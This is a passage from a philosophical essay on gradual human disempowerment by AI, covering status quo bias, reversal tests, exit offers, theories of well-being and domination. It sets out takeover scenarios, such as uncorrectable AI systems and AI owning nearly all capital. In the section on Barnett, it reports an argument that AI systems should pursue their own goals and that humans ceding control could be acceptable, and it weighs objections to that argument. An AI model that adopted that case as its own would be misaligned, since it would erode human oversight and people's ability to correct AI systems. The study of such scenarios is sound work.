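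People's gladness about a change is better evidence that the change was good if those who went without it aren't glad too. If people in countries that handed their institutions over to AI were glad, and people in similar countries that kept theirs wished they had handed them over, it would be harder to explain the first group's gladness as attachment to whatever had happened.

### When the later judges are different people

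A slow change could outlast everyone who saw it begin. The people judging it afterward would then be different from those who judged it beforehand, and might owe their existence to it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a society that decides to use up its natural resources. The policy affects whom people meet and when they conceive, so after a few centuries no one alive would have been born if the society had conserved them. If their lives are worth living, they can't say the policy made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He thought the policy could still be a bad choice, because one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person.

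AI-run workplaces, schools and dating services would also change who had children with whom, and therefore who was born. The people born after the change could be glad to exist and have no personal complaint, even if the people who would have been born had humans kept their influence would have lived better. If a survey asked them whether they were glad of the change, their answers would mix gladness about their own existence with approval of their institutions. Researchers could partly separate the two by asking them what they would recommend to a country that had not yet made the change. Harman draws a similar distinction in arguing that people can value deaf adults just as they are and still choose to treat deafness in a baby, though the claim that it is worse to be deaf is contested.

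Pettigrew's averages are also harder to use across generations. Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that every possible future contains the same number of selves, but different policies could produce populations of different sizes. Equal weights would also favour any change that lasted. With one earlier generation and three later ones, the earlier generation has a weight of 0.25 and the two options tie at 10. Adding a fourth later generation lowers that weight to 0.2, so handing over scores 10.4 and the alternative 10.

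The preferences of earlier people might deserve more than an equal share of weight if those people made sacrifices. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to help educate her and hoped she would go to university. The grandmother is dead, but Pettigrew argues that people who have justly benefited from someone's sacrifice owe some weight to that person's preferences. The principle also covers groups, so citizens who still enjoyed rights that earlier campaigners had suffered for might owe some weight to the campaigners' wish that people should govern themselves. That weight would be much less than a veto, and whether the dead may bind the living is a separate political question.

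### What a record of present values could add

Later people can give weight to earlier values only if they know what those values were. Opinion surveys already provide a partial record. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, discussed in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

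A historian in 2080 could learn from these answers that many Americans were worried, but not whether they would have minded losing influence if they stayed safe and comfortable, because neither question covered that. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may fear unemployment, fraud or extinction, and might be delighted with AI-run government if none of these happened.

A more useful survey would describe that outcome directly. It could have people imagine that incomes, health and public services had all improved but voters could no longer change what the government did, and ask whether they would count this as a loss. It could also ask how large an improvement would make up for it, and whether their answer would change if they knew their grandchildren would be content.

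The reasons people gave would matter as much as the totals. One person might object to AI-run government because she expects it to be cruel, and another because he wants a say even if it is kind. If the government turned out to be kind, later readers could conclude that her expectation was wrong. But they would know that their own contentment didn't refute his objection, even if they no longer wanted a say themselves.

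Earlier values can also be plainly worse than later ones. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, compared with 94% in 2021. Hardly anyone now thinks the views of 1958 should count against such marriages. Pettigrew allows for this by saying that fulfilling dead people's wishes benefits them only if those wishes were permissible, but later people still have to judge which were. They could judge more fairly if the record included the arguments behind the wishes, because many objections to interracial marriage relied on claims about race that later readers can check and reject. A wish to be able to vote out a government might hold up when checked in the same way.

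## Reversal tests and offers of a free way back

People who want to keep their influence over government may just be attached to what they have. If they had grown up under AI-run institutions, they might be equally attached to those. Psychologists and economists call this status quo bias, the tendency to favour the present state because it is the present state. People who prefer the present state for another reason, such as the expense or disruption of changing it, don't have this bias.

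### How strongly people favour what they have

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. In one, some students had inherited money and could invest it in any of four ways. Others had inherited a portfolio with a large part already in one of the four, and could switch at almost no cost. Across the decisions, options tended to attract more students when they were already in place:

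S = 0.17 + 0.83N

A = 0.83N

The share of students who choose an option depends on whether nothing is in place yet, that option is already in place, or a different one is. If two options would split the students evenly with nothing in place, about 59% choose the existing option when one of them is already in place, and 41% choose the other. The bias matters much less when people have a clear preference, since an option that 90% would choose with nothing in place gets only about 92% when it is already in place.

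When the researchers explained the effect afterwards, students were surprised and somewhat doubtful that it applied to them. So people probably can't rule out the bias just by examining their own motives.

The students had nothing at stake, and many of the groups were small. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the decisions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. It found the bias in decisions about safety budgets, investments and jobs, but little sign of it when people chose the colour of a car. Changing a colour costs nothing and holds no surprises. People offered a new job, however, may suspect drawbacks that the researchers didn't mention, so some of what looks like bias may be sensible caution.

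*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a 1991 survey of electricity customers in California that came closer to real life. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and about 6% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and about 6% wanted the reliable service.

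This evidence weakens the case of today's critics, but it also makes later contentment weaker evidence for the change. If people would split evenly between human-run and AI-run institutions when neither was already in place, the formula from the students' classroom decisions implies that 59% would prefer human-run ones today and 59% would prefer AI-run ones once those were established. That formula can't predict the politics of a whole society, but the same bias could make people resist losing influence now and resist regaining it later.

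### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to check for the bias. Their example was a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent, which many people think would do more harm than good. The test has four steps:

1. Take a change in some quantity that people think would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If they say yes, ask why the present amount should be better than both more and less.
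4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that most quantities could take many values, and very few of those are better than all the nearby values. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

The test applies easily to the town that handed its budget to an AI system. Before the change, residents could overturn 60 of the 100 budget decisions made each year. Suppose a critic opposes cutting that number to 50. If she would welcome an increase to 70, she passes, because she isn't treating the present number as ideal. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in a similar way. Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents more control over what their children are like, and he seems to think parents already have too much.

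A critic who rejects both 50 and 70 has to explain what is special about 60. Bostrom and Ord discuss several possible replies, three of which could apply to influence.

One reply is that the burden of making any change would outweigh the benefits. For example, the United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch. But a transition happens only once, while its benefits may last for generations, so this reply is fairly weak unless the benefits are small.

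Another reply is that change is risky. If the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains, it may be wise to keep the present amount even if it probably isn't ideal. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the results could also be better than anyone expects. But losing influence is riskier than gaining it, because residents who have too much say can vote to give some up, while those who have too little may be unable to take it back. The risk reply therefore justifies resisting a loss of influence better than it justifies resisting a gain.

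The critic could also argue that people's present amount of influence suits the institutions they live under. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because evolution would have removed a worse ratio. Courts, parliaments and councils have likewise adjusted over generations to citizens with a certain amount of say. But Bostrom and Ord note that evolution favours reproduction, not happiness, and that conditions may have changed since a trait evolved. Institutions may similarly have survived because they were stable or strong in war, not because they served people well. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people gained influence largely because states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If so, people are unlikely to have gained exactly the ideal amount.

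### Large changes and contented residents

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less decisive for large changes. Suppose the town has some ideal level of influence, and things get worse at the same rate on either side. Someone who thinks both 59 and 61 would be worse than 60 must believe the ideal lies between 59.5 and 60.5, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Someone who thinks both 30 and 90 would be worse than 60 only has to believe the ideal lies between 45 and 75.

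Gradual disempowerment is a large change made up of small ones. A critic can reasonably be unsure whether 58 would be better or worse than 60 and still be confident that 5 would be worse. This defends her overall view but doesn't help her object to any particular small step.

The test also covers only the consequences of changing a single quantity. Residents might want more say over schools and less over policing, which a single number would not show. Some people also object to AI-run government because they think people have a right to govern themselves, whatever the consequences. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

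The same questions apply after the change, when residents can overturn only five decisions a year. Suppose they are content and would refuse an increase to 15. If they would also refuse a cut to zero, they have to explain why five is the right number. They could again appeal to risk, saying that the system works well and they don't want to disturb it. But if the number they think is right is the one the AI system left them with, status quo bias is a more likely explanation.

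Residents who would happily give up the last five decisions pass the test because they consistently prefer less influence, but they may also be the ones whose wants have adapted most. The test can show that people's judgments depend on how much say they currently have, but it can't settle a disagreement between people who always want more say and people who always want less.

### The double reversal test

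Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to deal with appeals to risk and transition costs. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise it by the same amount, so people use the therapy and stay as they were. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to do so. Once the chemical is gone, people are as intelligent as if they had used the therapy without ever being poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for the therapy is strong even if the water was never polluted.

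We can test the town's contented residents in this way. Suppose a court backlog is about to cut the number of decisions they can overturn from five to three, so they set up a citizens' panel that can overturn two more, which keeps the total at five. Later the backlog clears, and the total will rise to seven unless they abolish the panel. If they would set up the panel and then keep it, they have a reason to think that seven is better than five, and that the panel would have been worth having even without the backlog.

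For a critic who thinks 60 is the right number, the story goes in the opposite direction, with a new law about to raise the total to 65. The critic must first decide whether to give the AI system the final word on five decisions to keep the total at 60. If the critic wouldn't, the test stops because there is nothing to reverse. If the critic would, and the law later lapses, the critic must then decide whether residents should take those five decisions back. A critic who would let the system keep them has a reason to think that giving it the five decisions would have been good from the start.

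Bostrom and Ord argue that the answers already reflect risk and transition costs, because people weigh these when they decide whether to reverse the first step. This is less clear for institutions. By the time the backlog clears, the town has already paid to recruit and train its panel. Residents might sensibly keep a panel that wouldn't have been worth creating. They might also keep it because they are used to it, in which case status quo bias would have affected the test itself.

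### What an exit offer has to include

Both reversal tests measure what people think of having more or less influence. An exit offer is a real or imagined offer to return to an earlier arrangement without expense or difficulty, and it tests whether people would go back. Their answers mean little unless the terms of the offer are clear.

The offer must restore the staff and time that residents need to challenge a budget, not just their legal right to do so.

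It must also be clear who would go back. One resident could return to doing her own paperwork while everyone else relied on AI, or the whole town could return to budget votes. Some arrangements, such as elections, can only come back for everyone.

People need to know what they would be choosing, including what budget votes achieved, what mistakes voters made and how well the present system performs.

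Finally, "no cost" should mean that people who return don't bear the expense of moving, such as retraining or a period of disruption, though they still accept the old arrangement's faults. If human budgeting leads to longer queues at the clinic, those queues are part of what residents are choosing. Someone also has to pay for the move, and if the rest of the town does, the offer is free only to those who return.

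If residents take an offer on these terms, they hadn't fully accepted their present situation, even if they had never complained. They could still be mistaken, because people who have only read about budget votes may imagine them as more exciting than they were. A refusal has more possible explanations, and each suggests a different follow-up.

| Why a resident might refuse | What might change the answer |
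|---|---|
| She prefers AI-run budgets | Evidence that they work less well than she thinks |
| She stopped wanting a say when she couldn't have one | Some years of having a say |
| She no longer knows how to read a budget | Training before she has to choose |
| She doesn't want to leave alone | An offer that covers everyone |
| She favours whatever is in place | A choice in which neither arrangement is the default |

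### Leaving the experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick described an imaginary exit offer, an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse it, which would suggest that they care about more than how their lives feel. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 84% of the 79 students given Nozick's case preferred reality.

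In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine by mistake and could go back to their real lives. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% said they would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison. The prison explains most of those refusals to leave. More surprisingly, 50% said they would stay even if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, meaning that people may prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real.

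De Brigard had only 24 students for each version, so the true figure for Monaco could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving the machine also meant losing everyone the students knew. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, found that people were much more willing to enter a machine if their family and friends had done the same. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought they should accept a permanent place in one. The figure was 68% among 101 others who read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

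Other experiments tried to remove the status quo. Weijers asked students about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had been much happier in the machine. A small majority, 55%, thought he should choose the machine. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, over 90% of 81 people chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that the choice made no difference.

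People therefore seem to value happiness, reality, company and familiarity, and we can't tell from a refusal to leave which of these led to it. The experiments also show that people might refuse to enter an arrangement but, once inside, refuse to leave. So if a population turned down an offer to leave AI-run institutions, this wouldn't show that earlier opponents of those institutions had been wrong.

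In De Brigard's story, as quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), those who stay will have their memory of the offer erased. But residents who refused a real exit offer would remember it, and might start to compare their lives with the one they had turned down.

### A platform that users won't leave alone

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and backed the offers with real money. Then they asked about a plan in which every participating student at the same university would deactivate too, and promised to carry it out wherever they could recruit two-thirds of the students.

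| Result for users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment they wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share of active users who were worse off because the platform existed | 64% | 48% |

The second row shows that, on average, students would have paid to be rid of these platforms, although the first row alone suggests that they valued them highly. Many students wrote that they kept using the platforms for fear of missing out. A general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the result, because students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted those apps to continue to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version they published in 2025.

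The participants were all students, and the offer covered only four weeks. They put the chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen at about 45%, so some may not have taken it entirely seriously. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

A similar trap could keep people in an arrangement that reduces their influence. Suppose a council starts to accept requests from residents' AI assistants. The assistants send so many well-argued requests that the council stops holding public meetings. Each household's situation has the following value:

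| What the other households do | Value with an assistant | Value without one |
|---|---|---|
| All use assistants | 7 | 2 |
| None use assistants | 9 | 10 |

If everyone has an assistant, a household that gives up its own drops from 7 to 2 because the council no longer hears from it. Every household would therefore refuse an individual exit offer, and a researcher might report that the whole town was satisfied. But if all households gave up their assistants together, each would rise from 7 to 10, so all would accept a joint offer.

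In this example the joint return would last, because a household that resumed using an assistant would drop from 10 to 9. If the household rose to 12 instead, each one would be tempted to resume, and the town would need a rule to stop them. Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest that this second case may be more realistic. Even when the other participating students were leaving too, users wanted an average of $40 to give up TikTok and $36 to give up Instagram.

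The same problem could affect whole countries. A government might refuse to take its institutions back from AI because it feared falling behind its rivals, but accept at once if the rivals did the same. A joint offer would also remove something that some people value, since about a third of TikTok's active users were no worse off for its existence.

### Making the offers more informative

A joint exit offer can reveal that people have been putting up with something most of them don't want, but it is much less useful for showing that people who accept an arrangement haven't adapted to it. Residents could refuse a joint offer, know all the facts and answer both reversal tests consistently, and still have stopped wanting influence only because they had none for so long.

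One improvement would be to let people try the older arrangement before they decide. The trial would have to last long enough for residents to see the results of their votes, which probably means several budgets. But a trial can create its own bias. Xiao and colleagues mention that shops offer free trials partly because customers come to treat the product as theirs and don't want to give it back. Residents who had spent three years with budget votes might keep them for the same reason.

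One remedy, following Weijers's stranger case, is to ask people who have spent equal time under both arrangements. Half of a group of towns could start with human budgeting and half with the AI system, then swap. Each resident would then have to choose between them, with no default. If most people chose human budgeting whichever system they had used last, familiarity would be a poor explanation for their choice. These residents would be something like Mill's competent judges, if the years under AI had not weakened their ability to take part.

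People who have lost the skills an arrangement requires should also have a chance to relearn them before they choose. Otherwise they may refuse only because they expect to do badly. Teaching people to run a budget might also persuade them that running one is important, so researchers could give a comparison group an equally long course on supervising the AI system. If only the first group then wanted budget votes back, the cause could be either their new skills or the enthusiasm they picked up from the course. Asking again a few years later might help show which it was, since enthusiasm usually fades faster than skills.

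Communities that never hand over their institutions to AI would make every offer of a way back more realistic. Other people could visit, learn from and join them, so nobody would have to leave alone. Their members may be unusual, however, because people who dislike AI would be more likely to move there or stay.

Researchers could offer people in each kind of community a switch to the other kind's arrangement. If 60% of people in each preferred their own arrangement and hardly any wanted the other, the result would resemble the one for Californian electricity customers, and neither group's contentment would show which arrangement was better. If most people in the AI-run communities wanted to switch and few in the others did, status quo bias couldn't explain the difference, because it would have inclined people in the AI-run communities to keep what they had.

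## Whether a loss that nobody regrets can be a catastrophe

Suppose that in 2150 AI systems run the world's economies and governments, and people live long, comfortable lives. They know what elections used to achieve, and many of them have spent years in places where people still vote. They would turn down a free return to the old arrangements even if everyone else went back too. A sceptic might argue that nothing catastrophic has happened to them:

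1. A change is a catastrophe only if it makes people's lives much worse or destroys much of what the future could hold.
2. A person's life is worse only if that person would judge it worse.
3. Once people have adapted to having little influence, none of them would judge their lives worse.
4. Therefore, no catastrophe has occurred.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these steps alone. Steps 2 and 3 are about people's lives, but step 1 also allows for a catastrophe that destroys much of what the future could hold. The sceptic has to add that the future held little of value apart from lives people would be content with. Step 3 also leaves out anyone who lived through the change and hated it. Their distress might be severe, but it would end with their generation, so the sceptic can treat it as a harm confined to the transition.

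### When a life counts as worse

Step 2 is plausible because people usually know more about their own lives than anyone else does. Its truth depends on what makes a life go well. Under each main theory, the sceptic can show that people's lives are not much worse only if a particular condition holds.

| Theory of well-being | Condition for the sceptic's argument to succeed |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | People feel about as good as they would have felt with influence |
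| Present desires | They want neither influence nor anything that depends on it |
| Informed desires | They still wouldn't want these things if they were fully informed |
| Past desires | They never wanted influence in the past either |
| Objective list | Influence isn't on the list, or other goods make up for most of its loss |

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. They reject step 2 as it stands, because people can misjudge how happy they are. Hedonists also compare people's happiness with how happy those people would have been if they had kept their influence, which they may be unable to imagine. If people in 2150 average 7 out of 10 for happiness but would otherwise have averaged 9, they have lost a great deal without knowing it.

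Theories based on present desires help the sceptic most, since lacking influence doesn't frustrate anyone who doesn't want it. But under these theories, people's welfare depends on whether they actually get what they want, not on whether they think they do. A man who wants elected representatives to write the laws, and wrongly believes that they do, is worse off without realising it. People who don't care about influence may also want something that requires it, such as lasting safety for their grandchildren.

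If only informed desires count, the answer depends on what "informed" means. People who have turned down a well-explained offer to regain their influence would probably still not want it after learning a few more facts. They might want it if being fully informed included knowing vividly what having it was like.

Past desires can explain why the loss is bad for people who once cared. A woman who spent her thirties campaigning to keep human judges may no longer care by 70, but losing them still defeats what she worked for. People born later never had such a desire, so the sceptic's argument succeeds for them. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a well-known reason to doubt that past desires count at all. A six-year-old might want to ride a roller coaster on his 50th birthday, but if he no longer wants to at 50, he has no reason to go. One possible reply is that the boy assumed he would still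 enjoy the ride, while the campaigner wanted human judges whether or not she went on caring about them.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and running one's own life, are good for people whether or not they want them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that "happy slaves" who let an AI system decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote would lead lives without any coherent subjective meaning. This is hard to believe if they find their lives meaningful. A more convincing claim is that they would lack something valuable even though their lives felt meaningful.

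These theories reject step 2 completely, but they don't automatically defeat the sceptic, because step 1 requires lives to be *much* worse. One voter among millions already has almost no effect on national policy, and few people think that somebody who never votes has a terrible life. Better health and more time with friends might make up for the loss. The philosopher Peter Railton objected in 1986 that something can hardly be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to them at all even when they were rational and well informed. His objection would support a weaker version of step 2, in which the judgment that counts is the one people would make under those conditions.

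### Lost potential and dystopias that people want

A change could also be a catastrophe because something far better was possible. For Ord, losing humanity's potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Ord divides permanent dystopias by how many people want them. Competition could trap everyone in one that nobody wants, and a totalitarian government could impose one that only its supporters want. In one that most people want, people might never recognise a serious injustice, or might replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines feel nothing. Bostrom has described a similar future, full of technological marvels but with nobody left whose welfare matters.

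The comfortable world of 2150 isn't clearly a dystopia of this kind. Ord describes a dystopia as having "little or no value", and ten billion pleasant lives have plenty of value. That world looks catastrophic only compared with what might have been. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could see disaster even in a world where everyone lives as well as today's richest people, if the alternative was vastly more happiness.

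Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which almost all activity goes into running AI systems, including vast computing facilities that serve no human purpose and run calculations people can't understand. This could be an enormous waste even if every household had all it needed.

The main difficulty is that potential is worth little if people would not have used it. Greaves considers defining potential as the value of the best future still possible, but hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Defining it as what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible also fails, because in many of the worst scenarios people don't act well. Greaves prefers expected value, which takes account of what people are likely to do.

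Whether the comfortable world counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the best possible future 1,000 and the comfortable world 60, and that people who kept their influence could expect a future worth 100. The comfortable world is a loss of 94% compared with the best possible future, but a loss of 40% compared with what people could have expected. Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe might require a loss of 90%, or perhaps 50%. The comfortable world would meet either threshold on the first comparison and neither on the second.

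### Being unable to correct errors

People who are content without influence may be in danger if conditions change. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described how this might happen. At first, goods and services become cheap and people enjoy their luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. Eventually it grows so much that land or energy becomes scarce. A government might then see it as "criminally decadent" for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual beings. The people would object, but would have no way to make anyone listen.

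Duvenaud admits to having no conclusive argument against people keeping a small share of the economy forever, since keeping them alive might be very cheap. But even a hedonist can accept that there is a risk, because the argument for it doesn't assume that influence is good in itself.

In a simple model, a century in which things go badly wrong has no value. While people have influence, each century has a 10% chance of going badly wrong, but they always put things right before the next one. Under AI systems that nobody can correct, once something goes wrong it stays wrong, so the risk builds up over the centuries.

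| Arrangement | Chance per century that things go wrong | Expected good centuries out of 10 | Expected good centuries out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can correct errors | 10% | 9.0 | 90 |
| Nobody can correct errors | 10% | 5.9 | 9 |
| Nobody can correct errors, but the AI systems are more reliable | 1% | 9.5 | 63 |

The last row contains the best reply to this argument. If AI systems made far fewer errors than people, a population that relied on them could be better off for a thousand years, even though it could never correct them. But over ten thousand years, it would do worse unless the chance of failure was no more than about 0.2% per century. Nobody knows how to confirm in advance that a system is that reliable.

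The model understates the risk of human control, because people can also make mistakes they can't undo. A nuclear war, for example, might destroy the institutions they would need to recover. If the risk of such mistakes were large enough, keeping humans in control could be the more dangerous choice.

### The kindly master

Relying on someone else's goodwill might be objectionable even if the goodwill never fails. The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates this with the ancient Roman image of a slave who has a kind master. He told the magazine Persuasion that the Romans thought having a master at all made people unfree. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes freedom as legal security in a standard range of choices, whatever other people want one to do. A slave lacks this security no matter how much the master permits.

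A contented slave is just as dependent as a resentful one, so the complaint about dependence still holds after people adapt. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, adds that a master can control a slave without ever interfering, because the slave tries to do what the master wants. Similarly, a town council might drop every proposal that it expects an AI system to block.

In this account, a powerful party dominates a weaker one if it can interfere as it chooses without having to answer for doing so. An AI system could therefore make all of a town's decisions without dominating the residents, provided they could hold it to account and overrule it.

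Some critics object that this definition makes everyone unfree, even citizens of a well-run democracy, because any person's neighbours could band together and overpower them. Pettit's supporters can reply that domination comes in degrees and that good laws reduce it.

A more serious problem for applying the idea to gradual disempowerment is that there may be no master. People might depend on thousands of competing companies, governments and AI systems, none of which controls the overall result. Depending on such an impersonal system may not count as domination, just as depending on the weather doesn't. The complaint of domination would then be strongest against owners who could still change the system, and would disappear once nobody could. But a system that nobody can change seems worse, which suggests that people have reason to object to helplessness as well as to masters.

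The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose criticism Pettit answers, thinks people really object to being subordinate to someone else, not to a lack of freedom. If he is right, much depends on whether the AI systems are persons or only tools that some people use to rule others.

### The case for peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial standpoint. In a January 2025 online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett compared humanity with the aristocrats who lost influence during the industrial revolution. Their decline did not necessarily make individual aristocrats worse off, and industrial growth benefited most other people. Barnett also argues that people and AI systems could trade to their mutual advantage, and that if AI systems have interests that matter for their own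 sake, they should be free to pursue their own goals peacefully and lawfully, as children are when they grow up. Barnett acknowledges standing to profit from AI but says these views came before the company.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects even AI systems whose goals differ from ours to be conscious and share human moral concepts. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett said that a future in which people receive under 1% of world income but live well would be acceptable, and is more likely than one of poverty and oppression.

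On one part of the argument, Greaves similarly concludes that it would not necessarily be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if other intelligent, sentient beings replaced humans as the dominant species.

The comparison with aristocrats correctly shows that a group's members can prosper while its share of power shrinks. It also shows that a group may regret a loss that most people consider an improvement. Many aristocrats mourned their decline, but their regret doesn't make it a catastrophe.

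The decline of the aristocracy differs from gradual disempowerment because power passed to other humans. Factory workers and shopkeepers could feel pleasure and pain, whereas the benefits of an AI civilisation might go to systems that feel nothing. The new holders of power also needed clean water, food and safe streets as much as the former aristocrats did, so policies that served one group usually served the other. The aristocrats' descendants lost their privileges but could still vote, take jobs and stand for office, so they had roughly as much influence as other citizens. After gradual disempowerment, people might have no influence.

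In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud cites the same aristocrats as a warning. He says they had the land and the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and ended up a little poorer while their society became much richer.

Ian Turner, another participant in the 2025 discussion, asked what people could offer AI systems that did almost everything better. Barnett replied that people could live on property and investments, as retirees do. Turner answered that AI systems might earn a higher return on capital and eventually own nearly all of it.

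Both could be right. Suppose people start with 99% of the world's capital and earn 4% a year, while AI systems start with 1% and earn 8%, and everyone reinvests everything. After about 122 years, people are roughly 120 times richer but own only half the capital. After 244 years, they are over 14,000 times richer and own about 1%. They could buy far more of anything that machines can produce in quantity. But if the price of land rose in line with total wealth, they could afford only about 1% of it, or under 200 square metres each for eight billion people. They would avoid this only if they kept the land they already owned and the law continued to protect their ownership.

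Barnett expects the law to protect people from more powerful AI systems. Each of us is extremely weak compared with everyone else combined, but we don't live in constant fear of losing our lives or property. Turner doubts that such laws would bind superintelligent systems, and asks whether chimpanzees could have protected their habitat with a legal system. Present laws protect weak individuals partly because most people are weak on their own and need the same protection. AI systems might value property rights among themselves but have no similar reason to extend them to people.

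People who care about AI systems as much as they care about humans can still oppose handing over power. One commenter on *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* argued that human values are a decent guide to what is impartially good, and probably a better one than random goals. Duvenaud suggests that people should keep control and then decide what to do with the future. They could still choose to share it with AI beings if they concluded that was best. Wiblin pointed out that if some things are good whatever anyone thinks, machines might achieve them without human approval. But Duvenaud thinks competition would by default favour beings that pursue growth for its own sake.

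Barnett also argues that preventing an AI takeover might only delay the loss of human control, perhaps only briefly on an astronomical scale. If so, prevention would achieve much less than people usually suppose. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to find out which AI systems are conscious and to influence what kind of beings succeed humans.

### Bad, very bad, or as bad as extinction

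A change is bad if a better alternative was available, so even a small, reversible change can be bad, such as a village losing control of its school for a year. Pettit holds that any degree of domination reduces freedom somewhat, which supports calling a change bad if it leaves people in 2150 with a master. But treatment matters too, and most slaves would have strongly preferred a kind master to a cruel one. The kindly-master argument is therefore a reason to call such a change bad, but it doesn't show that the change is very bad.

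Scale can make a change very bad even if each person loses little. If ten billion people's lives are each 1% worse, the total loss equals the value of 100 million whole lives, although some philosophers deny that small losses to different people add up like this. If the loss is irreversible, it also affects every later generation. But a temporary change can also be very bad, like the Second World War, which lasted six years.

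Extinction would destroy everything good in all those future lives. If every future life is 1% worse, the loss is only 1% of what extinction would destroy, however many people there are and however long humanity lasts. Leaving aside far-fetched cases, disempowerment would have to be global and permanent, and destroy most of the future's value, to be as bad as extinction.

The comfortable world could meet that condition if the future people gave up would have been many times better, or if the comfort was unlikely to last. In the error-correction model, people who can't correct errors start with lives as good as those of people who can, but they expect 9 good centuries out of 100 instead of 90, a loss of 90%. If Barnett is right about AI systems, the systems' own flourishing might make up for such a loss.

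Sienicki and Sienicki list extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and note that permanent disempowerment is possible despite material prosperity. Calling all three existential catastrophes doesn't make them equally bad. People also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Someone who thinks it would be no great loss, because nobody would be left to suffer, might consider permanent disempowerment much worse.

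Contentment makes it harder to tell whether a loss is irreversible. If nobody has asked for power back in 300 years, it may be unclear whether the AI systems would return it. People who could get it back would have a way to protect themselves if conditions worsened, even if they never used it. Their world could therefore be much further from an existential catastrophe than an equally comfortable one where people could not regain power, although people in both might report being equally satisfied.

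## Paternalism and the right to judge for other people

Anyone who says the contented people of 2150 have suffered a catastrophe disagrees with them about their own lives. Critics may call this paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices or overruling their judgment for their own good. They could be objecting to judging that people have lost something, to telling them so, or to overriding their choices.

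### Judging, telling and overriding

Suppose Ruth lives in a town that still votes on its budget. She visits the town that handed its budget to an AI system and concludes that its residents have lost something important. She then publishes an article telling them so. Years later she becomes a minister and orders the town to bring back budget votes.

Ruth's judgment doesn't deprive the residents of anything. She may be wrong or smug, but everybody forms opinions about how other people live. A rule against doing so would also forbid the residents from thinking that Ruth wastes her evenings at meetings.

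Telling them is riskier because, although the article might help residents who had never heard of budget votes, it might also lead outsiders to stop taking the residents' opinions seriously. Who is speaking also matters. Terlazzo argues that an individual who thinks her neighbours are wrong about what is good is using her freedom of conscience, which a state doesn't have. If a state declares some people's deepest values false, it creates two classes of citizens, those it trusts to know their own good and those it doesn't. As a contrast, Terlazzo notes that people can accept the rule giving each American state two senators without agreeing about morality, whereas the Declaration of Independence is a statement of moral truth.

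Overriding the residents needs much more justification, because they are the ones who suffer from Ruth's mistakes. If budget votes lead to longer queues at the clinic, the residents will be the ones waiting. Even if Ruth is correct that they have lost something, she may have no right to force them to take it back.

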